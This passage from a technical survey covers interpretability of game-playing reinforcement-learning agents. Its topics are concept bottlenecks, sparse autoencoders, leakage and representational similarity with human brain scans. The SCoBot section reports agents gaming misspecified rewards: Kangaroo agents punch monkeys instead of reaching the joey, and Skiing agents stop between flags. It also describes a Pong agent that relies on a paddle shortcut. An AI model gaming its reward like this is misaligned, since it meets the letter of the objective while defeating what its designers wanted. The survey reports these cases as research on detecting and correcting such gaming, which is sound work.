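Evidence from play is mixed. Ruoss and colleagues tested a small version of their transformer, with 9 million parameters, on Chess960, and its rating fell from 2054 to 1539. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025), a transformer trained to copy moves followed the rules reliably in positions very unlike its training data. It adapted to Chess960 less well than programs that search, but against players on Lichess it did nearly as well as in standard chess. A network that had only memorised standard patterns would probably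 have done worse. The two studies used different networks, so neither result directly explains Lomasov and colleagues' probe scores. A better test would record whether a single network finds the right move in each of the 240 positions and compare its failures with the probe's.

### A game in which the rule is known

With chess, nobody has a complete list of the concepts that a strong player needs, so researchers can't check a discovered concept against a correct answer. Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, used a much simpler task in which they could. In their version of the Game of Hidden Rules, an agent sees nine objects and puts them into four buckets one at a time. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each shape:

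| Shape | Bucket under rule 1 | Bucket under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 3 |
| Square | 2 | 0 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 |

One of the two rules applies throughout an episode, but the agent is never told which. It sees only whether the game accepts or rejects each move. Since the rules disagree about every shape, one move is enough to show which rule applies. A sensible agent would try one rule and switch if the game rejected its first move. It would make one mistake in about half of all episodes, an average of 0.5 rejections for every nine objects.

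The agent was a six-layer transformer that learned first from successful moves generated by a script, mainly so that it would produce valid moves, and then from reward. In the episodes that Tan and colleagues show, it behaves as expected. It begins as though rule 2 were in force. When the game rejects a triangle in bucket 2, the agent puts the next triangle in bucket 3 and continues with rule 1. Its weights were fixed by then, so it must have used the history of moves and responses to switch rules.

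To look for concepts inside the agent, Tan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a vector of activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number in the list is a feature. If *h* is the original vector, *ĥ* the version rebuilt from the features and *z* the list of features, training minimises:

‖*ĥ* − *h*‖² + β(*z*₁ + *z*₂ + …) + 0.1 × (squared error in predicting the agent's action scores)

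The first term keeps the features faithful to the activations, the second keeps most features at zero, and the last pushes the features to preserve information about the agent's choice. The training uses no concept labels, and the researchers compare the features with labels afterwards.

Some features had a clear meaning in terms of the rules. One became active when the agent put a circle in bucket 1 at the start of an episode. This move succeeded about half the time, as we would expect if the agent was trying rule 2 before it knew which rule applied. Another was active when the agent put squares in bucket 2, and those moves were consistently correct, as they would be once it had identified rule 1.

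For a broader test, Tan and colleagues selected features that were at least 80% precise, meaning that at least 80% of the decisions on which a feature was active involved its shape or bucket. At least one selected feature was active on 78.5% of the relevant decisions for shapes and 100% for buckets. However, when they treated all the selected features for a bucket as a single detector, only 51.3% of the decisions it picked out involved that bucket, because each feature's few errors fell on different decisions and added up.

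These scores are also easier to achieve than they sound. The autoencoder had thousands of features, and a feature active on only one decision is perfectly precise for whichever bucket that decision involved. Enough of these rare features together could cover most decisions, even if none represented the bucket in general. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can hide redundant features, but they report no comparison with an untrained agent. The shape and bucket are also parts of the agent's own move, which the autoencoder was trained to preserve, so it is not surprising to find them among the features.

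The most interesting concept is which rule the agent believes is in force, and the eight concepts in the broader test do not include it. A feature for rule 1 should activate after a move based on rule 2 is rejected, whatever the shape, and stay active until the episode ends. Because the correct rule is known, researchers could check this at every decision. They could also switch the feature on before the first move and see whether the agent starts with rule 1 instead of its usual choice.

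## Agents built to decide through named concepts: robot teams and Pong

In most of the experiments so far, researchers took a trained network and searched it for concepts. Researchers who use a concept bottleneck build the concepts in from the start, so they can read or overwrite a concept's value directly. The Sokoban researchers first had to find each concept's direction in the activations.

### How the bottleneck works

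The design comes from supervised learning. A network that grades arthritis from a knee scan might first estimate the space in the joint and the presence of bone spurs, and then compute the grade from those estimates alone. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, adapted this design to teams of reinforcement-learning agents. Each agent's policy has two parts:

observation *o* → concept estimates *ĉ* = *f*(*o*) → action chosen from π(*a* | *ĉ*)

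The second part receives only the estimates. Training makes the following combined loss as small as possible:

*L* = *L*_RL + λ(*L*₁ + *L*₂ + … + *L*ₖ)

*L*_RL is the ordinary reinforcement-learning loss, which trains the agent to choose actions that bring more reward. Each of the other terms measures the error in one concept estimate, using squared error for numbers, such as positions, and log loss for yes/no concepts. The simulator provides the correct values. The constant λ sets how much the concept errors count relative to reward. Grupen kept these errors out of the reward so that agents would not learn to avoid situations in which their estimates were poor.

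Training forces the concepts into the agent, so a bottleneck can't show that an agent would learn a concept on its own. But if the agent performs as well as an unrestricted one, and no other information passes through the layer, the chosen concepts are enough for the task. If overwriting an estimate changes the action, the agent uses the information in that unit, although that information may not match the unit's label.

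### Teammates in a shared kitchen

Grupen trained teams in three games from Melting Pot, a collection of multi-agent environments. The agents are characters in simulated grid worlds, not physical robots. Each agent observes its position, its orientation and an image of the 5 × 5 squares around it. In Collaborative Cooking, two agents bring tomatoes to a pot and deliver the soup. The concepts include where each agent is, which way it faces, whether it is holding a tomato, a dish or soup, and how many tomatoes are in the pot.

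With λ at 0.5 or below, the concept agents could earn as much reward as ordinary agents in every environment. Above 0.75 they did worse, and at 5 or more their reward fell to zero everywhere except the simplest kitchen, because the concept errors dominated training. The ordinary agents had the same layers, including the narrow one, but no concept loss. The comparison therefore shows that giving the units fixed meanings need not reduce reward, but not whether agents without a narrow layer would have done better.

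To find out whether two agents were coordinating, Grupen overwrote every concept each agent estimated about its teammate and measured the change in the team's reward. One kitchen had ingredients and tools on both sides, so the agents could work together or separately. In one team, the first agent took tomatoes to the pot while the second fetched dishes and delivered the soup. Overwriting the teammate concepts made this team's reward collapse. In another team, each agent cooked alone on its own side, and the same change had no effect. In a kitchen where each agent could reach only some of the ingredients and they had to pass items across a counter, reward fell almost to zero for every team.

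The test can miss some kinds of coordination. In another chapter of the thesis, Grupen describes simulated pursuers that cannot see one another but coordinate through fixed roles, such as always approaching from the same side. Two cooks with fixed roles might also need no information about each other, so overwriting that information would change nothing. Grupen therefore takes a lack of effect only as evidence that the agents are not using signals from each other directly.

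A "lazy" agent contributes nothing to the team's reward. To detect lazy agents, Grupen overwrote each agent's estimates about itself, such as its own position. Reward dropped sharply if both agents had been working, but overwriting the estimates of an agent that had never moved had no effect on reward. Reward dropped slightly in a third team, where only one agent was productive but both used the same workspace.

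Grupen treats the size of the drop as a measure of how much an agent contributes. However, an idle agent given false information about its position might move into its teammate's way, and the resulting drop would make the idle agent look useful. This could explain the small drop in the shared workspace.

Something similar happened in Clean Up, a game in which agents harvest fruit that grows only if somebody cleans a nearby river. When Grupen overwrote concepts, the rewards of agents 1 and 2 changed together, which suggested that they were coordinating. To check this, Grupen recorded every agent's average reward after each intervention and used a regression to find interventions with similar results. The strongest link was between two of agent 1's concepts, the nearest pollution and the orientation of agent 4. Agent 1 had been using them to tell when agent 4 had gone to clean the river, so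 that it could eat the fruit in the area agent 4 had left. Overwriting either concept made agent 1 collide with agent 2, so their rewards changed together even though neither agent was modelling the other.

In Capture the Flag, Grupen ran the interventions during training, when the red team began to win. One red agent was affected by changes to its estimates of itself, the blue attacker and its own flag. The other was affected by changes to its estimates of every player and both flags. Grupen inferred that the first was defending and the second attacking, and recordings of the game confirmed this.

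Grupen overwrote the cooks' concepts about their teammate one at a time, and reward fell only when the teammate's orientation was overwritten. The replacement value might have been unlike anything the agent normally received, so Grupen repeated the test using the typical estimate for the teammate's most common orientation. Reward still fell. When Grupen trained new agents without orientation as a concept, they relied on whether the teammate was holding soup. Grupen concludes that such teams depend on narrow, brittle conventions. But the orientation unit could also have carried other information about the teammate, a problem called leakage.

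### The wrong paddle in Pong

Leakage is less of a concern if reward cannot alter the concept values. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents of this kind for Atari video games and called them Successive Concept Bottleneck agents, or SCoBots. They choose an action in three stages:

1. A program lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as type, current and previous position, size and colour.
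2. Fixed formulas compute relations from these properties, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. An action selector uses the properties and relations to choose a move.

The selector begins as a small neural network that learns from reward. The researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that a person can follow. In Skiing, for example, one path leads to "right" because the horizontal distance from the skier to the left-hand flag is more than 15 pixels.

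Delfosse and colleagues trained SCoBots and ordinary deep agents on nine games for 20 million frames each. They also "guided" some SCoBots by removing concepts they considered irrelevant and, in some games, adding rewards based on those that remained. The table gives average scores for six of the games.

| Game | SCoBot, unguided | SCoBot, guided | Deep agent | Random play | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
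| Pong | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.4 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Boxing | 97.1 | 69.0 | 90.3 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| Freeway | 32.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 0.0 | 29.6 |
| Seaquest | 1,055 | 2,411 | 837 | 68 | 20,182 |
| Kangaroo | 2,777 | 4,050 | 790 | 52 | 3,035 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −6,530 | −23,004 | −17,098 | −4,336 |

The researchers report that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents on every game, which is broadly right, although the guided version did clearly worse in Boxing. The comparison also favours SCoBots, because their object lists came almost without error from the game's memory, while the deep agents worked from pixels. When the researchers simulated an imperfect detector that missed 5% of objects and misplaced the others by a few pixels, a neural-network version of the SCoBots did noticeably worse only in Kangaroo. The scores are good evidence that simple facts about objects are enough to play several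 of these games well.

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The unguided SCoBot scored higher than the human, but its decision tree showed that it largely ignored the ball and positioned its paddle according to the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle. The game's programmers had made the opponent follow the ball with a slight delay, so the height of the opponent's paddle was almost interchangeable with the ball's, with a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers, which may have made the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

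This is the same kind of shortcut as braking whenever the car in front brakes, and an ordinary game of Pong can't expose it. Delfosse and colleagues therefore made the opponent invisible while letting it play as before. The scores of both the SCoBots and the deep agents fell to the level of random play. Saliency maps of the deep agents hadn't revealed the shortcut, because they marked the ball and both paddles as important, which looked sensible.

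Hiding the paddle could also harm a deep agent by giving it an unfamiliar image. In the researchers' other altered game, the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball but stays visible, so the test is fairer in this respect. They conclude from the two games together that saliency maps can be a poor guide to an agent's reasons.

The researchers corrected this by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training again. The new SCoBots played well whether or not the opponent was visible, and scored 17.5 in the ordinary game. Deleting only the distance between the paddles might not have been enough, because a network that receives both positions can subtract one from the other. When the researchers removed all the relations in a separate test, the neural-network version did significantly worse in only one of the nine games, while the decision trees did worse in six.

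The concepts also helped Delfosse and colleagues correct a badly chosen reward. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to her captured joey, but agents earn more points by staying at the bottom and punching monkeys. The researchers added a reward for progress towards the joey, and the guided SCoBots then completed the level. In Skiing, they first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags, but it learned to stop between them, so they added a reward for speed.

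Altered games are a fair test of an agent only if the change doesn't make the task harder for everyone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) checked this by having people play simplified versions of Atari games. In a version of Bank Heist with two police cars, they averaged 242 points, compared with 269 in the original. In a changed version of Amidar, they averaged 360 instead of 115. Individual scores varied widely, but on average people adapted without difficulty. If an agent's score collapses after such a change, the cause is probably what the agent learned rather than a harder game.

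### What a value of 0.73 can hide

The SCoBot's concept values meant what their labels said, and the fault lay in which one it used. When reward can shape the estimates, the labels themselves may become misleading. Suppose a driving agent's only concept is "pedestrian ahead", but the best action also depends on whether the road is icy. Training could produce these values:

| Pedestrian ahead | Road | Concept value | Rounded | Action |
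|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Dry | 0.07 | 0 | Keep going |
| No | Icy | 0.27 | 0 | Slow slightly |
| Yes | Icy | 0.73 | 1 | Brake gently |
| Yes | Dry | 0.93 | 1 | Brake hard |

A person who sees 0.73 will assume that the agent is fairly sure there is a pedestrian, but the action layer uses the same number to represent "a pedestrian, on ice". Nothing in the display indicates ice, and the concept's accuracy is still 100% because its rounded value is always correct.

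The combined loss explains why an agent might learn this. The log loss is −ln 0.73 ≈ 0.31 for the two icy cases and −ln 0.93 ≈ 0.07 for the dry ones, an average of about 0.19. With λ = 0.1, the code adds only 0.019 to the total loss, and handling ice properly could easily reduce the rest of the loss by more than that. A larger λ increases this penalty, but the agent could still encode ice with values closer together, such as 0.98 and 0.99.

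*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the information that the estimates ĉ provide about the correct output *y* beyond what the yes/no concepts *c* provide:

leakage = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*H* is the remaining uncertainty in bits. If the four situations are equally common, knowing only whether there is a pedestrian leaves two possible actions, or 1 bit of uncertainty. Knowing the exact value leaves none, so the leakage is 1 bit.

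*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage, because the extra information helps with the task. If "icy road" were also on the concept list, the pedestrian unit would be leaking information about another concept. The paper also counts side channels as leakage, because they let information reach the output without passing through the named concepts.

Evidence of leakage comes mostly from image classifiers. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an early demonstration in which a network had to classify handwritten digits as odd or even from only two concept values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) warns that even accurate concepts can leak, as when a unit labelled "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team. To detect leakage, it proposes predicting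 the output from the concepts that should be least relevant to it. If the network's estimates of those concepts predict the output better than their true values do, the estimates must contain extra information.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which shuffles the concept labels among the training images. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images, so a network that decides only through the labelled concepts should do no better than chance. Networks that rounded their concept values stayed at or near chance. One design with continuous values was almost as accurate as with the correct labels, so its accuracy hardly depended on what the concepts meant. Researchers could test an agent the same way by shuffling the concept labels during training and measuring how much reward it still earns.

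Grupen tested for leakage in the Clean Up agents by replacing all their estimates with the true values. In the driving example, this would change 0.73 to 1, and the agent would brake hard on ice. The Clean Up agents' reward fell only slightly, which Grupen takes as a sign of slight leakage. Grupen did not run this test on the cooking agents, whose results are the ones leakage might explain. Their orientation unit outputs continuous scores for the four directions, which can hold plenty of extra information. If the scores also encoded what the teammate was doing, overwriting them would destroy the coordination, and a new team trained without the orientation unit might encode that information in another unit, such as "holding soup". Grupen's interpretation may still be right, but replacing the orientation estimates with the true orientations would have been a more direct check.

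The simplest defence is to round every value to 0 or 1 before the action layer receives it. This removes the code in the driving example, but also the agent's only information about ice, so the agent would drive worse. Rounding also discards real uncertainty about whether a concept is present, which is why *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* looks for a way to reduce leakage while keeping continuous values. Adding "icy road" to the list of concepts would be better, but the researcher would have to know it was missing.

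Another defence is to stop the reward loss from adjusting the concept estimates. In the simplest kitchen, Grupen's agents earned about as much reward when trained this way, so they probably had not gained much from leakage there. Some leakage can still occur because estimates can carry extra information by accident. If pedestrians are harder to see in icy weather, even an estimator trained only to detect pedestrians will give lower values on ice, and the action layer can learn to use those lower values as a sign of ice.

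A low leakage score doesn't guarantee that the concepts affect the output either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four bottleneck designs, scoring leakage as the extra information about the correct output that the concept estimates carried beyond the true concept values. The standard design scored 0.052, two others about 0.10, and the fourth 0.002. But the fourth design predicted the answer from the image rather than from its concepts, so extra information in the concept estimates would have done little to improve its predictions.

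### Choosing and labelling the concepts

Grupen's simulator supplied the correct concept values throughout 25 million training steps. At one step per second, a person would need about 290 days without a break to label a single concept, so labels are much harder to get outside a simulator. *LICORICE* (2024) trains concept-based agents with fewer labels. Labelling only a small batch at the start would save effort but could miss the new kinds of situations an agent reaches as it improves.

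Researchers also have to decide which concepts to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, automate this choice. They start with a long list of yes/no candidates and look for a short list that separates situations in which the same action would have different consequences. Let *Q*(*s*, *a*) be the total future reward an agent can expect after taking action *a* in situation *s*. The distance between two situations is:

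*D*(*s*, *s*′) = the largest value, over all actions *a*, of |*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*′, *a*)|

Suppose that, by day or night, braking is worth 5 and accelerating −20 when a pedestrian is ahead, while braking is worth 4 and accelerating 6 on a clear road. If the agent's only concept is "daylight", it cannot tell a pedestrian by day from a clear road by day, although the distance between these states is |−20 − 6| = 26. If its only concept is "pedestrian ahead", it cannot tell day from night, but the distance between otherwise identical states is 0, so the method would choose "pedestrian ahead".

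Raman and colleagues prove that the best policy using the chosen concepts loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ)² in expected reward, where ε is the largest distance between any two situations the agent confuses and γ is the discount factor, which determines how much future rewards count. When γ is 0.99, a typical value, the limit is 20,000ε, so it guarantees little unless ε is almost zero. They also prove that a strict version of their method finds the list of concepts with the smallest possible ε, but they relaxed one of its constraints in the experiments.

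The experiments tested the method on a pole-balancing task, a small grid world, Pong, Boxing and a simulation of insulin dosing for diabetes. The agents could use a quarter of the candidate concepts. With perfectly accurate concept values, the method beat the best of three alternatives (random selection and two simpler rules) by 5% to 159% in four of the five environments, but it did poorly in Pong. When a network had to estimate the concepts from images, the method or a variant that allows for errors was the best or close to it in all four environments tested, including Pong.

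Choosing concepts well also made human corrections more useful. The researchers deliberately weakened agents, then corrected a random half of the chosen concepts. Agents with concepts chosen by the new method earned the most reward afterwards, by a margin of 87% in the grid world but only 0.5% in Boxing.

In a further test, the method largely reproduced a list of 112 concepts that people had picked from 312 for classifying birds. This only weakly supports choosing concepts by their consequences, because picking the concepts that varied most gave the same list.

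This might not prevent the shortcut in Pong, where the candidate concepts include the heights of both the ball and the opponent's paddle. The two heights change almost together, so they distinguish nearly the same situations, and little in the method favors the ball's height. Someone who understands the game still has to check the list of concepts.

### Names added afterwards

Researchers can avoid labelling by letting the agents form their own concepts and naming them later. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, did this with teams that fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Each agent compresses what it has observed into a fixed number of concept slots without preassigned meanings, typically 8 to 24, and uses them to estimate the value of its actions. Training also requires a decoder to rebuild each agent's observation from that agent's slots, and the overall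 state of the game from the whole team's slots.

The teams won more than 90% of battles on one of the hardest maps. To name the slots, Sun and colleagues measured how much a small change in each slot affected the decoder's reconstruction of each feature, such as the state of a particular enemy. They then gave every feature its own slot, choosing the assignment with the highest total effect.

This procedure always produces names, whether or not they fit. Suppose the effects are as follows:

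| | Enemy 1 | Ally 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Slot B | 0.10 | 0.05 |

Assigning slot A to the enemy and slot B to the ally gives a total of 0.95, and the reverse gives 0.90, so slot B gets the name "ally 2" even though it is almost unrelated to ally 2 and slot A represents both units. Sun and colleagues' chart shows distinct blocks of strong effects, so many of their names probably fit better than this one. A researcher can check by looking at the strength of each match as well as the assignment.

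Even a well-matched name describes how a slot helps rebuild the observation, which may differ from how it affects the choice of action. In one battle, a slot that Sun and colleagues associate with a specific enemy became much more active just as the team began a coordinated counter-attack. Sun and colleagues interpret this as the team settling on a common target. This is reasonable, but the slot might have responded to the enemy without guiding the attack. Overwriting the slot, as Grupen did with named concepts, would show whether the team then chose another target.

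Naming a concept in advance doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn its usual meaning either. In *GRAIL*, Shindo, Rößler and colleagues (2026) gave Atari agents rules containing relations such as "left of" and let training determine when each relation holds. A fixed definition would be too rigid, since "left of the ladder" in Kangaroo is useful only if the player is on the same platform as the ladder. But they warn that an agent learning from reward alone could swap "left" and "right".

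To prevent this, Shindo and colleagues had a language model write a general definition of each relation as a short program, and penalised the agent for departing from it. If the penalty is too large, the relation stays too general to be useful in the game, and if it is too small, the relation can lose its ordinary meaning. They can also reduce the penalty gradually during training, which gives the agent more freedom to adapt "left of" to the game. But if the penalty reaches zero, nothing in the training keeps the relation consistent with its name any more.

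## Representational similarity: comparing game-playing networks with each other and with people

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares only which situations two systems treat as alike, so it doesn't need labelled concepts. Neuroscientists developed it to compare brains, whose cells can't be matched one to one. It can compare two game-playing networks, or a network and a person, in the same way.

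### From four game states to one number

Suppose a driving game can show a pedestrian ahead, a cyclist ahead, a parked van or an empty road. The researcher shows all four states to a network and records two activations for each: (1, 0) for the pedestrian, (0.96, 0.28) for the cyclist, (0.6, 0.8) for the van and (0.28, 0.96) for the empty road. These vectors all have length 1, so the cosine similarity of two states is the sum of the products of their activations. For the pedestrian and the van it is 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6. Doing this for every pair gives the network's similarity matrix:

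| Network | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Van | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Cyclist | 0.96 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Van | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.94 |
| Empty road | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.94 | 1 |

A person then rates how similar the same states are, from 0 to 1:

| Person | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Van | Empty road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
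| Cyclist | 0.9 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Van | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Empty road | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Every state is identical to itself, and the two halves of each matrix mirror each other, so only six pairs carry information. The researcher ranks them from most to least similar, because the person's ratings and the network's cosines need not use the same scale:

| Pair | Network's rank | Person's rank | Squared difference |
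|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian and cyclist | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Pedestrian and van | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Pedestrian and empty road | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Cyclist and van | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Cyclist and empty road | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Van and empty road | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 8. For *n* pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 48/210 ≈ 0.77

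The two systems largely agree. Their main disagreement is about the van, which the network treats almost like an empty road.

The comparison does not require matching the network's units to anything in the person. One system could have two activations and the other thousands, as long as both respond to the same situations. The six pairs are not independent, because each state appears in three of them. To test whether a correlation could be due to chance, a researcher shuffles the states in one matrix and recalculates the correlation. Four states have only 24 possible orders, so real studies need many more states.

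### Mirror-image states in a maze

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, asked whether different learning algorithms lead networks to treat the same states as alike. They built a similarity matrix for each network and compared the average similarity of certain pairs of states with the average over all pairs. They did not correlate one matrix with another.

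They chose the pairs using two notions of equivalence. Take a 2 × 2 grid with the goal in the top-right corner. From the top-left corner an agent should move right, and from the bottom-right corner it should move up. If we reflect the grid across the diagonal through the goal, and also swap "right" with "up" and "left" with "down", the two corners change places and the game stays the same. In general, two states are structurally equivalent if some relabelling *g* of states and actions turns one into the other while preserving the game's rules and rewards:

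*P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *P*(*g*(*s*), *g*(*a*), *g*(*s*′)) and *r*(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*g*(*s*), *g*(*a*))

*P* is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′, and *r* is the reward. This is called equivalence under an MDP homomorphism. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement-learning task. Under the second, simpler notion, two states are equivalent if the best action is the same in both. The two corners are equivalent under the first notion but not the second, because they need different actions.

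The main task was a labyrinth, first built for mice, in which the agent makes six left-or-right choices to reach a goal. Halvagal and colleagues trained one network as a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the future reward of each action and chooses the action with the highest estimate. They trained another with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the action probabilities directly. Both networks received a top-down view of the maze, had the same architecture up to their outputs, and learned to solve the task.

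Activations were organised very differently in the DQN and the PPO network. The DQN's activations were much more alike than average for structurally equivalent states, but not for states that shared a best action. The PPO network's activations were alike for states with the same best action, but not for structurally equivalent ones.

Some pairs of states were structurally equivalent and also shared a best action, which could have confused the comparison. Structurally equivalent pairs made up 2.4% of all pairs, and pairs that shared a best action made up 30%. Of the structurally equivalent pairs, 62% also shared a best action, so some similarity between same-action states was inevitable in the DQN. But only 5% of same-action pairs were structurally equivalent, far too few to explain the PPO result.

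DQN and PPO also collect their training data differently. To separate the effect of data collection from that of the learning objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third agent with Deep SARSA(*n*), which estimates values like a DQN but learns from its current policy's experience, as PPO does. In a smaller maze, its activations resembled the DQN's. This is good evidence that learning values was the cause. However, the SARSA agent also received extra reward based on its distance from the goal, which could have encouraged the network to group states by distance.

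Distance to the goal could also explain the similarity. Structurally equivalent positions in the maze are equally far from the goal and so have the same value. A DQN that represented only this distance would represent those positions similarly without representing a reflection. A maze with positions that are equally far from the goal but not structurally equivalent could separate the two explanations.

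Results from other games were less clear. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, both networks represented states with the same action similarly, but only the DQN represented mirror images as more alike than random pairs. In Pong, the DQN's representations of mirror images were only slightly more similar than average, and the PPO network grouped states by action only in its last layers.

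Halvagal and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects learning. They trained agents on one Atari game for 10 million steps and then moved them to another. Prior training raised the DQN's score in five of six combinations, once by only 0.01, and lowered PPO's in five of six. With three runs each, many of these changes were smaller than the variation between runs. The DQN did much worse at Pong after training on Space Invaders (5.89 instead of 11.78). Halvagal and colleagues attribute this to the change from vertical to horizontal symmetry, but Breakout has the same vertical symmetry as Space Invaders, and training on it first slightly improved the DQN's Pong score. They describe the link between representation and transfer as a correlation.

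The two maze agents had the same task and the same layers and performed equally well, so the training objective may affect how human-like an agent's organisation of states is. A person would probably see a Pong position and its mirror image as the same problem upside down, and the value-learning agent seems closer to people in this respect. An agent that groups states by which button to press could play just as well while organising them in a less human way. Halvagal and colleagues collected no data from people, so the comparison with human judgement is still a guess. It is also unclear what to expect of AlphaZero, whose shared layers serve both a policy and a value.

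### Deep Q-networks and people in a brain scanner

Cross, Cockburn and colleagues (2021), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to reveal how the brain encodes abstract state-space*, compared game-playing networks with people. Six adults each spent four and a half hours playing Pong, Space Invaders and the driving game Enduro during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The researchers trained a separate DQN on each game without any human data, then fed each network the frames participants had seen in that game.

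A linear model could predict from a DQN's activations whether a participant moved left or right, with an accuracy of 84.3% in Enduro, 75.0% in Pong and 67.9% in Space Invaders. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions beat chance even when the network and the participants differed in skill. In Pong, the DQN won by about 17 points on average while the participants roughly broke even, according to the scores that Cross and colleagues list.

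The main comparison with the brain used regression, not RSA. Cross and colleagues summarised each of the DQN's four hidden layers with 100 numbers, fitted a weighted sum of them to the activity of each voxel (a cube of brain 2.5 mm across), and tested the predictions on separate runs. The DQN predicted activity throughout the dorsal visual pathway, which runs from the visual cortex towards the top of the brain, and in the posterior parietal cortex and areas that control movement. In five of the six participants, it predicted activity better than all the alternatives, including the raw pixels, a DQN trained on a different game and a network trained only to compress and rebuild the images. Learning from reward in the same game therefore improved the predictions beyond what general visual processing achieved.

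Cross and colleagues used RSA on the brain data only for Pong. They recorded the positions of both paddles and the position and velocity of the ball in every frame, and built a matrix of how much the frames differed in these features. The matrix had a rank correlation of 0.53 with the DQN's third layer and 0.55 with its fourth, but only 0.058 with the pixels. It also correlated significantly with activity in early visual, posterior parietal, and motor and frontal areas in all six participants, as did the matrices for the DQN's last two layers. Both the network and the brain seem to turn an image of Pong into something closer to a list of object positions.

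Regression and RSA can disagree because regression chooses a weight for each feature, while RSA normally takes the activations as they are. If the ball's position has only a weak effect on a network's activations, regression can amplify that signal to match a voxel that follows the ball closely, but the signal contributes little to RSA. A network can therefore score well on regression because it contains information that can predict brain activity, without being organised like the brain overall, which a good RSA score would indicate.

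All the brain regions matched the network's last two layers best, rather than early visual areas matching early layers and areas further along matching later ones. By contrast, *Encoding neural representations of time-continuous stimulus-response transformations in the human brain*, which compared three kinds of DQN with people playing arcade games, did find parallels with the brain's hierarchy. The brain and the network also differed in their sensitivity to irrelevant visual changes. In Enduro, the weather and time of day change the colours without changing how to drive. Posterior parietal cortex best matched features that were insensitive to these changes, but most of the DQN's features still carried information about them.

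### An agent that learns the rules

In *The neural architecture of theory-based reinforcement learning*, Tomov, Tsividis and colleagues (2023) compared people with an agent that, unlike a DQN, has explicit rules, such as "the green square opens the door". The agent keeps a set of possible rules for how objects interact, updates their probabilities as it plays, and plans by using them to simulate what would happen. The researchers call its current set of rules a theory.

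Each of the 32 participants learned six unfamiliar Atari-style games in the scanner, with nine levels per game and a minute per level. Colours identified the objects, so the participants had to work out what each one did. Tomov and colleagues found evidence of the agent's theory in the prefrontal cortex. When the theory changed, matching signals appeared in prefrontal areas and in the occipital and fusiform areas, which process visual information. Like the main DQN comparison, this study used regression to link the agent to the brain.

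The effects are small. *Reason to Play* (Botos, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed scans from 21 of the participants and measured the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity. In visual cortex, the correlations were below 0.015 for predictions from vectors representing the agent's theory, from a DQN, and from a third agent that plans with a learned model. Language models trained to reason before answering reached about 0.07 to 0.10, even though they had learned nothing from these games beforehand. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in the signal.

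DQNs did much better relative to their controls in the earlier Atari study, but the participants there had practiced three games for hours and the networks had mastered them. In this study, people were still discovering the rules, and the DQN solved only 28% of the levels. A network's resemblance to the brain may therefore depend on how much the network and the person have each learned.

Agents that played more like people did not always match the brain better. The theory-based agent learned to win almost as quickly as people, while the DQN needed far more experience, yet both predicted brain activity poorly. The theory-based agent's vectors represented only its rules, not its planning, so this did not test the whole agent. The language model that played most like people was not the one that best predicted their brain activity. Brain scores stayed about the same when the prompt explained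 how such games work, and when 90% of the earlier observations were deleted. Botos and colleagues conclude that the match comes from how the models represent the current state, not from learning or planning.

### How different systems earn the same score

Dujmović and colleagues have shown that systems that rely on different features can look highly similar when those features vary together in the test stimuli. This is a clear risk in Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that Delfosse and colleagues' agent relied on the paddle instead of the ball.

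Suppose one system represents only the height of the ball and another only the height of the opponent's paddle. In four frames the ball is at heights 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the paddle is level with it every time. The differences between frames are the same for both systems, so the rank correlation is 1. If a researcher moves the paddle to heights 4, 0, 9 and 1, the six differences become:

- ball: 1, 4, 9, 3, 8, 5
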